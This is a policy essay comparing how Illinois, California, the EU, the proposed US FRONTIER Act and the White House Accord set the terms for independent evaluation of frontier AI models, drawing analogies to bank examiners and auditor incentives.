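Even an evaluator owned by a developer's customers would need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. A law can require the developer to allow the test. It can also set terms the two sides would otherwise negotiate: who selects the evaluator, who pays, what the developer must show, who receives the report, and what protects the evaluator from retaliation. By December 2026, Illinois, California and the European Union had adopted rules that set some of these terms, and a more ambitious bill, the FRONTIER Act, was before the US Congress.

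| Term | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Signed in September 2026 | In effect for developers that signed it | Pending in the House |
| Who selects | The developer | Apparently the client, from evaluators the state has approved or registered | The developer | The developer; the largest must pick a licensed verifier |
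| Who pays | The developer | Apparently the client | Not fixed, but some access must be free | The developer; an auditor's fee can't depend on its findings |
| What the developer must show | Everything the auditor needs | Apparently nothing, unless another law requires an audit | Suitable model versions, information and time | Unredacted records, systems and staff |
| Who receives the report | Two state agencies and, with redactions, the public | The audited company, in an earlier version of AB 1405 | The EU's AI Office | The Commerce Department and, with redactions, the public |
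| Protection from retaliation | For the developer's employees; none known for auditors | For employees, in an earlier version of AB 1405 | A ban on retaliation for testing released models | Immunity from most lawsuits for licensed verifiers, but no protection from being replaced |

### Illinois and California

Illinois is the first American state to make developers hire an independent auditor. Large frontier developers must do so every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must be experienced and must be given all the materials it needs, though it must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). It may have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier. The developer has 30 days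 to publish a redacted report and must send it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

A developer therefore can't refuse an audit or bury the result. But the auditor checks only whether the developer complied with the law's requirements for its own safety framework. If the framework commits the developer to 50 tests of biological capabilities before each release, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran them but needn't judge whether 50 were enough. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. That is an improvement, but a developer can still make its audit easier by promising less in its framework.

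The fines are small for companies of this size. Carahsoft lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer worth $1 trillion, $3 million is 0.0003% of its value, so bad publicity is probably the stronger sanction.

California has regulated the evaluators instead. SB 813 directs the state to set up a system to qualify and designate "independent verification organizations", according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law appears to require developers to hire an evaluator. The laws could still help a customer or court judge whether an evaluator is competent, and a later law could require audits by registered auditors.

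The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. It argued that there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors, so a registry would encourage questionable audits, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. The Chamber represents businesses that may have to pay for audits, but its concern is reasonable, because a listing on a state registry looks like a mark of quality even if the state has checked little beyond the paperwork.

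### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and the code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A developer that signs must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate its model, unless the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed or it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is hard to do without while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to search thoroughly.

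After release, the developer must give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and a version with the fewest safeguards. It must also publish its criteria for judging evaluators' applications. The code bars legal or technical retaliation against these evaluators for testing the model and publishing what they find, as long as they meet conditions such as disclosing vulnerabilities responsibly. This protection is close to the safe harbour researchers requested in 2024. However, the code doesn't oblige the developer to invite the same evaluator to test its next model before release.

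The Act gives the European Commission a stronger power than anything in the code. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can use Article 92 when a developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. Because the power is limited to these cases, it is unlikely to replace routine testing. But it is the clearest current example of someone other than the developer choosing who evaluates a frontier model.

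### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets more of the five terms than any of these laws. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire an outside verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier judges whether the framework and the precautions are adequate, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to do.

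The bill defines "adequate" as enough precaution for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would therefore have to estimate the benefits as well as the risk. Few evaluators have any experience estimating benefits, and the developer will know much more about them.

The bill would bar an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. This would stop Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire, from hiring it as an auditor, but it wouldn't stop OpenAI. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would count. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires annual audits of the largest online platforms, has a more precise rule. It excludes any auditor that, in the past 12 months, has sold the platform non-audit services related to the matters being audited.

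Licensed verifiers would be in a much better position than today's embedded evaluators in several ways:

- They could ask for any records, systems and staff reasonably necessary for their work, and would have to describe any material limits on their access in their reports.
- They would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a draft first.
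- The developer would have 14 days to explain in writing what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier would then say whether that is enough.
- If a federal or state official thought the developer had redacted too much from the public version, the Commerce Department could read the full report and decide.

A verifier that believed a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. No known agreement between a developer and an evaluator lets an evaluator's finding delay a release, so this would be the largest change in evaluators' influence.

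None of this is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as still with House committees. As introduced, it would override state rules on frontier AI audits, including the Illinois law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

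Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes within weeks, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### The White House Accord

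The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, fits on one page. Signatories commit to four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

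The Accord settles only one of the five terms, by sending the evaluator's report to the board committee. It provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could apparently comply by hiring a consultant sympathetic to it for a week.

In American public companies, a committee of independent directors hires the financial auditor so that the managers under review don't. AI developers could likewise let their new committees choose and dismiss evaluators as well as receive reports, without waiting for a law. The committee would still owe its duties to the company, but its members would have less reason than a product manager to want a lenient evaluator.

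### Public testers who still need permission

Government evaluators can still depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to models. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary cooperation, and the British government's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI isn't legally binding.

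Government evaluators are paid with public money and can choose their own staff and methods. They can also draw on classified knowledge of weapons that no nonprofit has. But developers still decide whether to give them access. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to government testing. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had still not given the British institute access to models before release.

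A government has more to bargain with than METR does, since developers want public contracts and light regulation. But it may also want things from developers, such as investment, which makes it less willing to offend them. Its policy can also change quickly. On his first day in office in 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that required developers to report their safety test results. In June 2026, he signed an order for a voluntary review of models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

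Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing in 2025. Their bill would require developers above a certain size to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. An institute with that power would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill, but it would need far more staff.

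### What bank examiners can do

Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank examiners is accurate about where they work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest of them all year. But the examiners' legal position is very different from that of embedded evaluators.

Examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They can also read customers' accounts and legally privileged documents, while Anthropic withholds both kinds of information from METR. Under federal law, a bank that shows its supervisor a privileged document keeps the privilege against everyone else. Legislators could copy this rule for AI evaluators, which would give developers much less reason to withhold privileged documents.

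A bank pays for its supervision through compulsory fees and can't ask for a friendlier examiner. If examiners find something seriously wrong, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives.

METR has more freedom than a bank examiner only in what it can publish. Bank examination reports are confidential, and an examiner who leaks one can face prosecution. When METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, it could say so publicly. An examiner would have told an agency that could act, but not the bank's depositors. Which arrangement is better depends on whether the agency acts. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had found many of the problems, but their superiors were slow to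 force the bank to fix them.

### The case for licensed private verifiers

The simplest argument for compulsory audits is that voluntary ones miss the companies that most need them. A developer that expects a bad report can decline to invite evaluators, while a careful developer that invites them takes on a burden its rivals avoid. A mandate removes both problems, along with the worry about future invitations that influenced the Hugging Face report.

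Giving the work to private organisations needs a separate argument, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can show they will achieve them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks their results and withdraws licences from those that fail.

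A private regulator can charge enough to compete with frontier developers for staff, which is hard to do on government pay. It can also change its methods faster than legislators can amend a statute. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, makes this second point in praising the FRONTIER Act, which licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom sponsored SB 813, wants a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", as quoted by Capitol Releases.

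Holding verifiers accountable for outcomes is difficult when the outcome is a rare catastrophe. If a careful verifier keeps the chance of a disaster at 1% a year and a careless one lets it rise to 2%, the chance of five years without a disaster is about 95% under the careful verifier and 90% under the careless one. The government would learn almost nothing from the results, so it would have to judge the verifiers' methods, which requires much of the expertise it hoped the verifiers would provide. Near misses and smaller incidents would help, as long as developers reported them.

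### Too few people, and too many boxes

Conflict-of-interest rules would shrink a field that already has only a few dozen organisations. If a legislature requires audits before enough evaluators exist, large consulting firms will fill the gap with people who are new to the subject.

This is a good argument for delaying a mandate but a weak one against having it, since organisations won't train many evaluators until they know someone will hire them. Illinois has allowed until 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire a verifier starts a year after the government licenses the first one with capacity for the work.

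Box-ticking is harder to fix. The Hugging Face investigators learned most from following up things they hadn't planned to look at, such as missing transcripts. An auditor with a fixed checklist and a fixed fee has little reason to do this. Under the FRONTIER Act, each verifier must submit a plan of its methods, and the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work. This wording should protect a verifier that follows an unexpected lead, but a cautious manager might still prefer to stick to the plan.

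The bill also protects a verifier's licence when a model it approved turns out to be unsafe, if the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This is fair, but it rewards verifiers for listing as many problems as possible. A verifier that reports 200 deficiencies is better protected than one that reports only the three that matter, and the developer's staff may miss those three among the 200.

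### Verifiers that compete to be lenient

If developers choose among licensed verifiers, they can choose the least demanding one. Gujarat's pollution audits were also compulsory, but they were often misleading when plants picked and paid their auditors.

Even public supervisors can compete this way. Banks can't choose their examiners, but they can sometimes change regulators by changing their legal form. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which relied on fees from the institutions it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide ran into severe trouble within months, and Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

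The threat of losing its licence gives a verifier a reason to report problems, but that threat can be too weak. Suppose a verifier has three developers as clients, each worth 10 a year. An adverse report would lose it that client with probability 0.9, at an expected cost of 9. If it stays silent, the truth comes out with probability 0.2, and the government then revokes its licence, losing it all 30. The expected cost of silence is 6, so the verifier is better off staying silent.

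For a verifier with five clients, staying silent would cost 10 and honesty would be more profitable. But perhaps only about half a dozen developers are large enough to need a verifier, so at most one verifier could have five of them as clients. The competitive market Freedman wants would leave each verifier with only one or two clients, and so with less to lose by staying silent.

Another remedy is to raise the chance of discovery. With three clients, honesty is more profitable once that chance exceeds 30%. The FRONTIER Act lets the government order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings. These could work like Gujarat's back-checks if a different organisation carried them out. The bill also gives licensed verifiers immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without some immunity, few organisations would take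 the job, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity this broad removes most of the threat of lawsuits, which gives financial auditors in the United States a reason to be careful.

### Capture of a public examiner

A government could avoid competition among verifiers by examining companies itself. But public examiners can also come to see things as the company does, particularly if they spend years in its offices and hope to work there later. In 2009 David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis and found that its staff were too deferential to them. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, later said the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

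Political pressure may be a bigger danger in AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would license verifiers, review disputed redactions and order extra assessments. An administration that wanted faster releases could appoint someone who agreed, and every verifier would know that the official who licensed it wanted them too. The bill reduces this risk slightly by requiring Congress's audit office to report each year on the market for verifiers and on how independent they are of the industry. A fixed term for the official would reduce it more.

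### What happens to the evaluator's bargain

When the law requires outside evaluation, a developer loses its most powerful option, which is to admit no evaluators at all. How much this helps a particular evaluator depends on how easily the developer can find another.

In the earlier hold-up example, an evaluator could spend 30 on tools worth 50 at one developer and 5 elsewhere. It would end up with 27.5, less than the tools cost, so it wouldn't build them. Now suppose the law requires the developer to have an evaluator or pay a penalty of 20, and no other evaluator is available. The two sides together then gain 65 by agreeing, and an even split leaves the evaluator with 5 + 32.5 = 37.5, enough to justify the tools. But if the developer could hire a rival and still get a value of 20, the joint gain would be only 25. The evaluator would end up with 17.5, less than it would get without the law.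 A shortage of evaluators therefore reduces coverage but strengthens the bargaining position of those that exist, and a mandate helps them most if it also guarantees a term of several years.

The same gap appears with retaliation, since none of these laws is known to stop a developer from replacing an evaluator that has just criticised it before release. A modest rule in American securities law could help. A public company may change its financial auditor, but it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. The departing auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's description. A similar rule would put little burden on an AI developer that had good reasons for changing evaluators, and the letter need not reveal anything confidential.

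Protection for the developer's own staff is also incomplete. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act protected employee whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill does not. Illinois requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and California lets certain employees sue over retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini. California's law protects reports to the authorities and within the company, so it may not cover an engineer who told METR about a faulty monitor. A verifier with a legal right to interview staff would learn more if the law also protected the staff who spoke to it.
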